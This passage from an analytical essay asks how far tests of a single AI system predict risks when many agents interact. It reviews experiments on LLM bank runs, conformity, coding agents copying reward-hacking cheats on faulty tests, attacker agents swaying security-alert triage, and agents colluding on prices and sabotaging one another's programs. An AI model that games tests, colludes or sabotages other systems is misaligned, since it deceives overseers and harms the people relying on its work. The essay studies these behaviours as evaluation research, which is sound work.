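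They became more consistent once each received its own slightly inaccurate signal of *θ*, and followed the rule that theory predicts, redeeming if the signal fell below a cut-off. This is only partly reassuring, because the theory itself predicts panics. Its cut-off is near 0.57 with these numbers, so investors who follow it will sometimes abandon a sound fund. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab interview *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025), Kazinnik called language models the safer choice for stability but the less predictable one. Her study covers only one language model, which knew the exact payoff formula and made a single decision.

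Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, found far more problems when agents had to decide repeatedly. In their bank-run game, 15 depositors choose in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw. They see the bank's finances as of the previous round but not one another's choices. Withdrawals force the bank to sell assets at a discount, which weakens it for the remaining depositors. Fu and colleagues used seven models from six families, including GPT, Claude and DeepSeek, with the same model playing every depositor in a run. The bank failed in 77% of runs, although it would have survived if everyone had stayed. In a similar game, where eight lenders decide whether to renew a loan, the borrower defaulted in 83% of runs.

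Fu and colleagues chose parameters that put the bank near the point where its survival depends on what the agents do, so the 77% does not estimate how often real banks would fail. Each depositor reported a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation used it to draw the action at random. A depositor who reports 5% in every round has a 46% chance of leaving within 12 rounds, so mild caution can add up to a run. No agent faced the same decision alone, so the experiment does not measure how much of the caution came from the presence of other depositors.

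### Conventions and collective opinions

Games in which agents have to agree on a word provide stronger evidence that groups can differ from their members. In a 2025 experiment by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, groups of language models settled on shared conventions and developed collective biases that the individual agents did not have. Flint, Aiello and colleagues extended the experiment to groups of many sizes in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025).

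Flint and colleagues used a game that repeatedly paired two agents at random and had each pick one of two words. Both gained 100 points if their words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters but knew nothing about the rest of the group. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, and each group consisted of copies of a single model. The researchers took an agent's choice with an empty memory as its individual preference.

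GPT-4o started with no preference between "White" and "African", but groups of 24 settled on "African" more often than not. As the groups grew, the share that did so rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100%. Groups could also reverse an individual preference. Llama on its own preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". All four models made nearly the same opening choices between "her" and "his", yet Phi-4 and QwQ-32B groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

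These differences come from how each model responds to its memories. After a failed match, for example, one model may switch words more readily than another, and over thousands of encounters a small asymmetry like this can decide the outcome. Early luck matters less in a larger group, so the asymmetry decides the outcome more reliably. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents for one combination of model and words to about 10,000 for another.

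"Absent in single agents" therefore means absent from the opening choice. An agent has 1,365 possible memories in this game, and Flint and colleagues recorded the model's choice probabilities for each one. They ran the large simulations from these records after checking that small groups of live models behaved in much the same way. Testing one model at a time could therefore provide the information needed to predict the group, but a single question with an empty memory did not. Another weakness is that the game rewards agents for matching, so some kind of agreement is unsurprising. The prompt also asked the model to forecast the choice of a "Player 1", to avoid triggering its safety training.

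*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents conformed without any reward for it. The experiment used nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, mostly with groups of 50 agents. At each step, one agent saw a list of the opinions that all the others supported and chose one to support. It had no memory and no other information.

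Let *m* be the share of agents that support opinion A minus the share that support B. De Marzo and colleagues found that the probability of choosing A fits

*P*(*m*) = ½{1 + tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]},

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number *β* measures how strongly a model follows the majority, and *h* is its bias towards A. This is a response function, and the group settles at one of its fixed points, where

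*m* = tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)].

With *β* = 2 and a bias of *h* = 0.2, an agent that sees an even split chooses A 69% of the time, and a group that starts evenly split ends up with about 99% on A. But if more than roughly 72% start with B, the group settles at about 94% on B and can stay there for a very long time. With a stronger bias of *h* = 0.3, every group ends up on A, however it starts.

For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck on the opinion it would not choose if it started evenly split. The figure was about 60% for a small Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 Mini. The formula also predicted fairly well how many stubborn agents were needed to tip a group. In one trial, 35 stubborn agents moved a group of 50 to the other opinion, and the group stayed there after they left. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, the group moved back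 even after 225 stubborn agents had joined.

De Marzo and colleagues' evidence supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that aligning individual agents "provides no guarantee of collective safety". They call a group misaligned when it supports the opposite of what it would have chosen from an even split, whether or not that opinion is harmful, and the pairs of opinions include cats against dogs. The agents also had no information except the list of opinions. An agent with a task, some evidence and a reason to be right might give the majority less weight.

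### Cheating among coding agents

The most extensive comparison of isolated and grouped agents is about reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to report any task they could not complete. An agent could cheat, for example, by making its program return the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

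Working alone, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put copies of the model in teams of 4 and 16 that shared a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each marked accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A third of the team agents had cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions rather than to the presence of teammates. The sentence said that the system would accept any program that passed the tests they could see. When lone agents were given the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and only 4 of 68 team agents cheated after Vaid removed it from their instructions.

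In later experiments, Vaid planted a cheat in the file and changed one detail at a time. Agents copied the cheat less often when the file marked it as rejected, but this did not stop the spread. When an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw the results still cheated. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a note that an audit had later overturned the decision to accept the cheat. Agents seem to treat acceptance partly as permission, but the planted code also gives them a method that works. All 84 agents repeated the cheat when it came from a teammate, and 72 of 84 did when the file presented it as their own earlier attempt, so most of the effect in that comparison did not require a teammate.

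Vaid tested whether cheating could spread from one agent to others in networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest work. On one problem, cheating among the remaining agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. This gap may overstate the influence of neighbours, because Vaid did not assign most of the cheating neighbours at random. When the honest agents issued warnings, the warnings kept the final rate on this problem at 12%. On a second problem, none of the agents cheated.

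The effect also depends on the model. Vaid found it in every OpenAI model he tested and in two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. That ranking may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Vaid's study shows that a low rate of cheating in isolation can greatly understate the rate in a team. Its main weakness is that Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with one faulty test. It is unknown how often a first cheat would appear in ordinary work. Vaid suggests that developers let agents see other agents' graded work during evaluations.

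### The same rule with different models

*Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, July 2026) compares groups of agents with other groups. In each game, three agents hold different amounts of a resource and must together contribute enough to reach a target. If they fall short, a rule determines who is eliminated. Chen tested five rules with seven models in 228 combinations of resources and targets, for a total of 33,924 games. Each game used three copies of one model.

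With Gemini 3 Pro, the safest rule was to eliminate the richest agent after a failed round, which eliminated 9% of agents on average. That rule was the least safe of the five for four other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which lost 58% of its agents. The safest rule for those four was to eliminate nobody until the end, and then everybody if the group had still failed. They lost almost no agents under that rule, while Gemini 3 Pro lost 41%.

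The rules create different incentives. Suppose three agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and need 10. If the rule eliminates the poorest agent after a failed round, the two richer agents can contribute nothing, let the poorest be eliminated, and still reach the target with their 11 units. Every model did something like this to some extent. For GPT-5.1, the wording of the rule mattered as much as the payoffs. When the rule named the agent that would bear the loss, the group eliminated that agent in 81% of one-round games, compared with 22% when the payoffs were identical but the agent was anonymous.

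Chen's results show that how these rules rank by safety depends on which model operates under them. They do not show how much being together changed the agents' behavior, because the game cannot be played alone and Chen did not include a version of the decision that an agent makes alone. Elimination is also a crude stand-in for the penalties a firm might impose on its software agents, such as a smaller budget.

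### Why the results differ

These experiments differ in what agents can see and what they stand to gain.

| Experiment | Do agents see others' actions? | Does matching others pay? | Do others affect an agent's payoff? | Behaviour in groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Yes, all earlier trades | Sometimes, if the price adjusts slowly | Only through the price | No herding without specific guidance |
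| Fund redemption | No | Yes, in the middle range | Yes | Q-learning agents moved together, language models split |
| Bank run | Only their effect on the bank, a round late | Yes | Yes | Most banks failed |
| Word matching | Yes, recent partners' choices | Yes, directly | Yes | Most groups agreed on one word |
| Opinions | Yes, everyone's current opinion | No | There are no payoffs | Many groups could get stuck |
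| Coding | Yes, others' code | No, but copying a cheat passes the test | No | Most models copied the cheat |
| Shared target | They see who is eliminated | No | Yes | Depended on the rule and the model |

Seeing others' actions is not enough to make agents follow them. Hansen and Lee's traders could see every trade but mostly left the trades out of their calculations, since they had a signal of their own and a simple way to turn it into a price. De Marzo and colleagues' agents had only information about others' actions. Vaid's agents had other information, but it indicated that honest code would fail, and they could pass by copying a teammate's cheat.

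Models can also conform without being rewarded for it. A reward for matching explains why Flint and colleagues' groups reached agreement, but not which word they chose. The opinion experiment offered no reward, and many models still followed the majority.

The third difference matters most for endogenous risk. Fu and colleagues' third game, which used the same seven models, supports this. Fifteen backers decide whether to pledge money to a project that needs 14 pledges, and they get their money back if it does not go ahead. A backer who waits does less damage than a depositor who withdraws, because waiting leaves the existing pledges intact while a withdrawal makes the bank weaker for the other depositors. Only 23% of these projects failed, compared with 77% of the banks.

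The bank game is repeated, so a partial withdrawal in one round becomes bad news in the next, and the damage has time to build up. In the fund game, each investor makes one decision and nobody can react to it, so differences between the agents produce only a partial withdrawal. Repetition may explain much of the contrast between the two studies, although they also used different models, prompts and payoffs.

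### From small games to deployment

A small game can show that a behaviour is possible. Vaid's experiments show that a model that rarely cheats alone can cheat most of the time after seeing a teammate cheat, which is enough to refute the claim that isolated behaviour always carries over to groups. Games also let researchers change one condition while holding the rest fixed, which is very hard to do in a working business.

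These experiments are much less useful for estimating how often such things will happen. Experimenters choose the payoffs, often so that a group could settle on either outcome, and they tell the agents which role to play. Changing a few words can also change the results. One sentence about acceptance raised cheating by lone agents from almost none to 44%, and swapping two colours made a competent trader wrong every time. Firms write their own instructions, so a percentage measured with one prompt is a poor guide to what will happen with theirs. Many of the models tested are also small or several generations old, and De Marzo and colleagues found that more capable models follow the majority more closely.

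Most of the groups consisted of copies of one model. That resembles a thousand firms that all buy the same purchasing agent, but not a market with many suppliers and human customers. Real agents also usually work for someone and can sometimes ask that person before acting. But they may run for months and share files, prices and queues with thousands of others, which gives feedback far more time to develop than the 12 rounds of a bank game.

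None of these experiments tested anything like the parts shortage. To predict it, a researcher would need to know the instructions firms actually give their purchasing agents, how much each agent orders as deliveries slow, and how much spare capacity the factories have. The first two are facts about the agents, and an experimenter could measure them by showing a single agent longer and longer delays, but no experiment on a model can measure the factories' spare capacity.

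## What a test of one system says about many

Showing one purchasing agent longer and longer delays is still a single-system test, because no other agent takes part. The test holds the other systems fixed, as premise 3 describes, but at several values in turn. Premise 4 does not account for this possibility. Whether a single-system test gives any information about aggregate risk depends partly on what the experimenter varies and records.

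### Levels and response functions

A level is one number that describes how a system behaves under one set of conditions. If deliveries take ten days and the purchasing agent orders the wrong quantity 2% of the time, that 2% is a level. A response function describes how the system's behavior changes as a condition changes. To measure it, the experimenter sets the delivery delay to ten days, then fifteen, twenty and thirty, and records the order each time. If the agent orders half a day's extra stock for each extra day of delay, its response function is a straight line with a slope of 0.5.

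Most safety results in system cards are levels, such as the share of malicious requests that a model refuses. OpenAI's tests with adaptive attackers come closer to a response function, because they can measure how often the model resists as attackers get more attempts. But they vary how persistent the attacker is, not how other deployed systems behave. A developer could often turn a level into a response function by repeating the test while varying what the other systems appear to be doing.

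### What one copy reveals about the rest

The no-information reading, on which no test result should change anyone's estimate of aggregate risk, is false because systems can share faults. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new purchasing model misreads a common date format. A test catches the fault nine times out of ten when it exists and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it still has the fault is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.90), or about 1.1%. If a thousand firms use the model, the pass also lowers the chance that they all order for the wrong month from 10% to about 1.1%.

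The test is this informative because the copies are alike. If each firm ran its own unrelated model, a pass by one would provide no information about the other 999. Similarity stops a common shock from averaging out in Nagaraj and Lee's theorem, but it also lets a developer look for the shock by examining a single copy.

A pass is weaker evidence about rare faults. If a model mishandles one order in 100,000, a thousand trials have a 99% chance of missing the problem. A thousand firms that each place a hundred orders a day would see the error about once a day. Scattered errors would be a nuisance, but a date such as 29 February could trigger them all at once. Firms also add their own instructions and tools, which can introduce faults the developer never had a chance to test for.

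A response function gives information about feedback too. Suppose a factory fire slows deliveries by four days, and deliveries slow by a further *g* days whenever all the firms order one extra day's stock. With a slope of 0.5, the total added delay *D* is a fixed point:

*D* = 4 + 0.5*gD*, so *D* = 4/(1 − 0.5*g*).

If *g* is 1, the delay grows from four days to eight. This calculation uses Nagaraj and Lee's multiplier with 0.5*g* in place of *λ*, and the 0.5 comes from a test of one agent. Belykh and colleagues similarly used the average effect of individual walkers to calculate the crowd size at which a bridge starts to sway. Flint and colleagues simulated groups of thousands using a single model's responses to each possible memory.

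A test of one system can therefore give some information about many. It gives the least when it records only a level and the harm comes entirely from feedback. For example, the margins of German petrol stations with only one rival rose only if both stations used pricing software.

### The same error rate with different outcomes

The claim that single-system tests are insufficient is easier to defend. Imagine two models that check invoices and can read a shared record of other agents' recent decisions. Working alone, each wrongly approves 4% of invoices. When the error rate among other agents rises by 10 percentage points, the first model's error rate rises by 2 points and the second's by 8.

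Either model, tested alone, would have an error rate of 4%. In a large population of the first model, the error rate *m*, in per cent, settles where *m* = 4 + 0.2*m*, which is 5%. In a large population of the second, it settles where *m* = 4 + 0.8*m*, which is 20%. The second population reaches that rate gradually, as agents that see others make mistakes 4% of the time start to make them 7.2% of the time, then 9.8%, then 11.8%, and so on.

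Measuring the response function would distinguish these two models but would not be enough to predict the parts shortage. The table shows the total delay after the factory fire when all purchasing agents have a slope of 0.5.

| Further delay when every firm orders one extra day's stock (*g*) | Total added delay |
|---|---|
| 0.2 days | 4.4 days |
| 1 day | 8 days |
| 1.8 days | 40 days |
| 2 days or more | Grows until something else stops it |

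The value of *g* depends on the number of firms and the factories' spare capacity, which a test of the agent leaves out. The slope still shows which conditions are dangerous. With a slope of 0.5, the delay keeps growing once *g* reaches 2, but with a slope of 0.1, *g* would have to reach 10.

*AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* describes a similar gap in financial rules, which require investment firms to test and monitor their algorithms, keep to order limits, and have circuit breakers that can pause trading. The paper criticizes regulators for often assuming a direct chain of cause and effect from one component to the failure of the whole system. No component is faulty in the parts shortage, so a test for errors would pass the agent even if the test recorded the slope exactly.

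### Twelve agents and two security alerts

Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, measured how well tests of isolated agents predict the behaviour of a group. Twelve copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, acted as security analysts, and each had to escalate an alert for human review or dismiss it as harmless. As in Flint and colleagues' word game, the agents met in random pairs, remembered five encounters and earned points for matching their partner's choice. Magistrali and Shani thus instructed the agents to conform, and studied which choice a group would settle on.

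They wrote six versions of the alert, from highly suspicious to almost certainly innocent. Alone, the model dismissed the most suspicious version with probability 0.01 and the most innocent with probability 0.89. Groups settled near the choice the model preferred alone, so the isolated results were informative about groups, at least in these two clear cases.

The exception was a pair of alerts in the middle that differed only in a minor log record, which was missing from one and had arrived late and matched the rest in the other. When the model worked alone, it dismissed the alert with the missing record with a probability of 0.388 and the complete one with a probability of 0.345. In groups, the probabilities were about 0.26 and 0.54, so the gap grew from 0.043 to about 0.28 and reversed direction.

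The group's ordering was more sensible, since a complete record is a better reason to dismiss an alert. Neither alert came with a rule that made dismissal wrong, so the result shows that interaction changed a borderline judgement, not that it made the agents unsafe. The gap measured in isolation also depended on the order of the two choices in the prompt. It was 0.085 with escalation listed first, as in all the group runs, and almost zero with dismissal first. The published 0.043 is the average of the two orders.

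#### Forecasts from calm groups

Magistrali and Shani then tried to forecast how the group would behave if joined by attackers that always dismissed the alert. They let twelve honest agents interact for fifteen rounds and recorded *g*(*d*), the average probability that an agent dismisses the alert when it remembers *d* dismissals by its last five partners. (This *g* is unrelated to the one used for the factories.) For the alert with the missing record, the probability rose from 21% with no remembered dismissals to 66% with five.

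If honest agents dismiss the alert at a rate *m* and *k* of the twelve agents are attackers, a remembered choice is a dismissal with probability

*φ* = ((12 − *k*)*m* + *k*)/12.

The forecast treats the five memories as independent draws, so the number of dismissals among them follows a binomial distribution. Averaging *g*(*d*) over that distribution gives the rate at which honest agents will respond:

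*F*(*m*) = Σ C(5, *d*) *φ*ᵈ(1 − *φ*)⁵⁻ᵈ *g*(*d*), with *d* running from 0 to 5.

C(5, *d*) is the number of ways to place *d* dismissals among five memories. The forecast is the fixed point *m* = *F*(*m*). For the alert with the missing record and no attackers, it is about 0.245, close to the 0.26 observed in the groups.

The main forecasts concerned the complete alert. Magistrali and Shani fixed them before running the attacks.

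| Attackers among the 12 agents | Forecast dismissal rate | Measured dismissal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.599 | 0.606 |
| 4 | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| 5 | 0.680 | 0.685 |

All three forecasts were within 0.008 of the measured rate. The success criterion was lenient. It allowed errors of up to 0.05, and Magistrali and Shani point out that a constant guess of 0.65 would also have met it. But that guess would have had an average error of 0.029, compared with 0.006 for the forecasts, and someone who had seen only the calm rounds would have had no reason to choose it. Guessing that the calm average would continue gives an average error of 0.11.

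The researchers chose this type of model after seeing attacks with one, three and six attackers, though the forecasts used no data from those attacks. The same response curve also met the criterion in later tests with groups of up to 48 agents, but it tended to predict slightly too many dismissals in those tests.

#### Forecasts from a single agent

A developer who tests one system before release has no calm group to observe. To imitate that position, Magistrali and Shani gave a lone agent invented histories with different numbers of dismissals and used its responses to simulate the group. For the complete alert, this overestimated the dismissal rate in a calm group by 0.18. This may be because the invented histories did not resemble the ones agents build up by interacting, but the experiment does not establish the reason.

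The single-agent method did well when an explicit rule prohibited dismissing an alert with a missing audit record. The model broke this rule less than 0.2% of the time when it acted alone. In a group with six attackers that gave no arguments, the honest agents broke it about 1% of the time, close to the single-agent estimate. This was an easy test because the rate was also about 1% before the attackers joined, so any method that predicted almost no change would have done well.

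When the attackers argued for dismissal, the honest agents broke the rule nearly 5% of the time. Arguments had a larger effect on the borderline alert with the missing record, as long as the honest agents could not see one another's reasons. Three silent attackers raised the dismissal rate by 0.07, while three that gave an expert-sounding justification raised it by 0.21. A response function based only on the number of dismissals cannot distinguish these cases, so an experimenter has to know which features of other agents' behaviour matter before measuring the response to them.

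With six attackers on the same alert, the calm response curve underestimated the dismissal rate by 0.07 over five rounds and by 0.11 over thirty. Agents that remembered the same number of dismissals dismissed the alert more often during the attack than in calm rounds. The calm rounds also provided little evidence about the conditions an attack creates, since they included only 11 decisions by agents that remembered five dismissals. Analysts who estimate volatility from quiet markets have the same difficulty. An experimenter testing a lone agent can avoid this shortage of evidence by inventing as many extreme histories as needed.

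All these results come from one small model with a prompt that rewarded agreement. Magistrali and Shani also tried models from the Qwen, Gemma and Phi families, but those models' answers to the alerts varied too little to support forecasts, so it is unknown whether the method would work for them. The abstract's conclusion that individual audits "cannot reliably predict population behavior" fits the borderline alerts. It means that the audits are not sufficient, though the clear cases show that they still provided information.

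### Why response functions may not last

Even an accurate response function describes a system only at the time of the test. Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique. A relationship estimated from past behaviour may change when policy changes, because people adjust to the new policy. *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976) criticised the statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. These models treated people's responses as fixed quantities that could be estimated more precisely with more data.

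The best-known example is the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In past data, periods of higher inflation tended to have lower unemployment, so the models implied that a government could keep unemployment down by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas explained the pattern by supposing that suppliers who see their own price rise cannot tell whether demand for their product has grown or all prices are rising. They therefore treat only part of an unexpected price rise as a reason to produce more. That part is

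*θ* = *τ*²/(*σ*² + *τ*²),

where *τ*² is the variance of individual prices around the general price level and *σ*² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If both are 1, suppliers respond to half of the rise. If a new policy makes the general price level more volatile and *σ*² increases to 3, they respond to only a quarter. An economist who had measured the response under the old policy would then overestimate it by a factor of two. A steady, fully expected rise in prices would produce no response at all.

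Lucas concluded that simulations with such models "provide no useful information as to the actual consequences of alternative economic policies". This is the no-information reading applied to economics, and it is probably the best precedent for premise 4. But Lucas thought the models forecast well over short periods. He also thought economists could predict the effects of a policy rule that people knew and understood, if they estimated how behaviour varied with the rule. In his notation, this means replacing the fixed response *θ* with a function *θ*(*λ*), where *λ* describes the policy (and is unrelated to Nagaraj and Lee's *λ*).

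A language model with fixed parameters is in one way easier to predict than Lucas's suppliers, because it does not work out a new strategy whenever the government changes its policy. Given the same instructions and inputs, it should respond in much the same way next year. But firms can change the instructions. After one shortage, a purchasing manager might tell the agent to hold sixty days of stock instead of thirty, and the slope the developer measured would no longer apply. Hansen and Lee's traders began to herd after one added prompt, and Nagaraj and Lee conclude from that experiment that operators set an agent's responsiveness through their instructions.

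Developers also update their models, and a record of updates may not capture every change. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) tracked one deployed agent and found that its performance changed even when no release was recorded. A firm that retests only after announced updates could therefore be relying on results that no longer hold. The study also found that the agent had improved, but its scores didn't show this because the people reviewing its work had changed. A stable score can therefore be misleading too.

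The systems and people around an agent also adapt. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) describes three ways this happens. People change their behaviour, as when pilots who rely heavily on autopilot lose some of their flying skill. Institutions change their rules, as financial regulators have repeatedly done in response to algorithmic trading. Other AI systems adjust, as when recommendation systems competing for attention respond to one another. In the purchasing example, factories might start to ration parts, and buyers might then order twice what they need, hoping to receive half. The agents would then face a kind of delay that no test had included.

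This objection applies to population tests too. *ADAGE* (2025) notes that simulations whose agents follow fixed rules are open to the Lucas critique. It lets the agents and their environment adapt to each other, which it says helps reduce the problem. A year-old population test could be as out of date as a year-old single-system test, so the Lucas critique gives no special support to premise 4.

#### Predictions that change their own outcome

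Machine-learning researchers study a related problem called performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. Lending is a common example. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes a lender that offers more loans at low interest because its new model predicts less risk. Some borrowers who had looked risky can then afford to repay.

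The effect can also run the other way. Suppose the default rate among a lender's customers is 4% plus 0.6 times the rate the lender predicts, because the lender charges higher interest when it predicts more risk. The lender predicts 4% and observes 6.4%. After retraining, it predicts 6.4% and the default rate rises to about 7.8%. Further rounds bring the rate toward 10%, where the prediction matches the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues call this point performatively stable, and they give conditions under which repeated retraining reaches one. In this example, retraining would never settle if each extra point of predicted risk caused more than one extra point of defaults.

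A stable prediction doesn't always mean a good outcome. At 10%, the lender's forecast is exactly right, but the forecast itself causes more than half of the defaults. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish learning, in which a model fits the patterns in a population, from steering, in which its predictions change the population. They also review performative power, a measure of how far a platform can steer its users through its predictions. A small lender has little performative power because its customers can borrow elsewhere.

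*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, divides the problem into two repeating steps. Someone optimises a model, and deploying it then changes the data. A safety test comes between these steps, and its result can also be performative, because a good result may persuade more firms to adopt the model. A developer might accurately measure the purchasing agent when ten firms use it and *g* is 0.02. If the published result then leads a thousand firms to buy the agent, its slope would still be 0.5, but *g* could rise to 2.

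### When passing a test makes systems more alike

If passing a test attracts users to one model, a pass could go with higher aggregate risk than a fail, as in the misleading reading. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) analyses a similar conflict in banking, between the safety of each bank and the safety of the banking system. A bank that spreads its investments lowers its own chance of failure, but if many banks spread their investments in the same way, they can become more likely to fail together.

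A small example has two banks and two unrelated assets. Each asset has a 10% chance of a moderate fall, which ruins a bank only if it holds nothing else, and a 1% chance of a crash, which ruins any bank with at least half its money in that asset. Two moderate falls at once also ruin a bank that holds both assets.

| | Each bank's chance of failure | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank holds a different asset | 11% | 1.2% |
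| Both banks split their money equally | 3% | 3% |

The second arrangement cuts each bank's risk by nearly three-quarters but makes a joint failure more than twice as likely. A supervisor who examined each bank separately would see only the lower individual risk and would prefer this arrangement.

Regulation can encourage this kind of similarity. *A simulation of the insurance industry* studies what happens when many insurers rely on the same few risk models. Under the European Union's Solvency II rules, insurers must use approved models, and few companies supply them. An error in one model can then affect many insurers at once. In the simulation, insurers defaulted more often when the industry used too few models.

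Suppose that a thousand firms choose among ten AI models to handle their purchasing, and each model has an independent 10% chance of a disabling fault. Without a test, the firms spread evenly across the ten. On average the faults disable 100 firms, and the chance that they disable at least half is about 0.16%. Now suppose that a test catches nine faults out of ten, as before, and every firm adopts the same model from among those that pass. The test then lowers the average to 11 firms but raises the chance of disabling at least half to 1.1%, about seven times as high.

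But if the firms spread evenly across ten models that had all passed, the average would still be 11, and the chance of disabling at least half would be below one in ten million. The rise in aggregate risk came from everyone choosing the same model. A published ranking encourages this more than a simple pass mark does, because only one model can come first. The one-in-ten-million figure is too optimistic, however, because models from different suppliers share many errors. Models that pass the same test may also share whatever faults it doesn't detect. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more often on wrong answers, so if competing developers all train their models to do well on one test, the models could still become less varied.

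The misleading reading also relies on an odd comparison between the chance of aggregate harm after a pass and after a fail. Firms rarely deploy a model that fails, so a failed model can do little aggregate harm. P(*H* | pass) may therefore exceed P(*H* | fail) even for a test that only reduces risk. Suppose that only one purchasing model exists and every firm will use it unless it fails. The test cuts the overall chance of a shared fault from 10% to 1%, although all the remaining risk comes from models that pass. Anyone deciding whether to require a test should compare the risk with the test to the risk without it. A test raises aggregate risk only if the similarity it creates adds more risk than it removes by catching faults. How strongly test results influence firms' choice of AI model is uncertain, so the misleading reading could be true of some tests but has little support as a general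 claim.

Defenders of common standards can reply that a standard may require a result without specifying a design. For example, a rule could require purchasing agents to read every common date format correctly and leave developers free to choose how. If the rule instead required every agent to use the same approved date-reading program, any error in that program would become a shared fault.

This reply does not always hold. In the finance models, a value-at-risk limit also requires a result and leaves the choice of assets to the bank, yet it can make many banks sell at the same time. Whether such a rule is dangerous depends on how it makes firms respond to a shared condition. A standard for purchasing agents could require a slope of no more than 0.1. That would make the agents more alike in the one respect that matters for the shortage, but safer as a group. With *g* at 1.8, the fire that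 slowed deliveries by 40 days would slow them by about five under that standard.

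## Testing many systems together

Premise 3 is that pre-deployment tests examine a system with the others absent or held fixed. Most do, but a test before release can include other systems. In finance, most stress tests before 2008 left out banks' reactions to one another, but the Bank of England (2024) has since reported on an exercise designed to include those reactions.

### The Bank of England's exercise

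The Bank calls its system-wide exploratory scenario the first exercise of its kind in the world. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses. Together they accounted for more than 60% of trading in British government bonds (gilts). The Bank asked them to imagine that geopolitical tensions suddenly hit markets worldwide. Over ten business days, interest rates jump, risky assets fall and stay down, and a hedge fund outside the exercise defaults.

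In the first round, which began in November 2023, each firm told the Bank how the shock would affect it and what it would do in response. According to the Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario*, a second round in 2024 built on the behaviour and interactions seen in the first. The firms therefore had to deal with the effects of their combined reactions as well as the shock itself.

The most useful finding was that many funds were counting on loans that the banks did not intend to make. Falling prices left these funds short of cash, and they planned to raise it through repo (short-term borrowing against bonds). The banks planned to tighten their terms and, in general, not to lend more at the start of the shock. A supervisor who examined either plan separately could have found it sensible without seeing the conflict.

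The Bank of England concluded that the firms' collective actions made the initial shock worse. Pension schemes and others sold corporate bonds faster than banks were willing to buy them, and that market stopped functioning. The gilt market kept functioning, partly because some kinds of fund held larger reserves than the rules required. The Bank warned that these funds might not always hold such large reserves.

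These results depend on what firms said they would do, with no money at stake. The detailed analysis covered only gilts, gilt repo, sterling corporate bonds and the related derivatives. The Bank of England acknowledges that a different shock or different starting positions would have changed the outcome. It still thought the method worth repeating, and its *Financial Stability Report* (2025) covers a further exercise on private markets.

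The number of rounds matters too, because two rounds are least accurate when the feedback is strongest. Suppose someone ran a similar exercise on the purchasing agents after the fire that slows deliveries by four days, again with a slope of 0.5. If *g*, the further delay when every firm orders one extra day's stock, is 1, the delay rises to 6 days after the first round of answers and 7 after the second, close to the eventual 8. If *g* is 1.8, the delay rises to 7.6 days and then 10.8, far short of the eventual 40.

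### Running copies before release

An AI developer can observe how a model behaves without having to ask it what it would do. The developer can start a thousand copies, watch them for a hundred rounds, then change one condition and run them again, which nobody could do with hedge funds.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments of this kind. In one, agents had to get jobs through a computer system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. The experiment produced an overload much like the one that coding agents could create in a queue of test runs.

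In another experiment, three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same amount, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. A test with only one seller could not have revealed this collusion.

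Joint tests can also reveal differences between models that might look equally competent when tested alone. Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same program to translate, but told each to use a different programming language and did not mention the other copies. With every model tested, some copies sabotaged one another's work, for example by disabling accounts or repeatedly shutting down another copy's programs. Of the 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

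Much larger groups are now practical. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. They ran an early version of the model, with one agent as leader and 999 as helpers. Each worked in its own closed environment without internet access, and they shared results through a code repository and a database.

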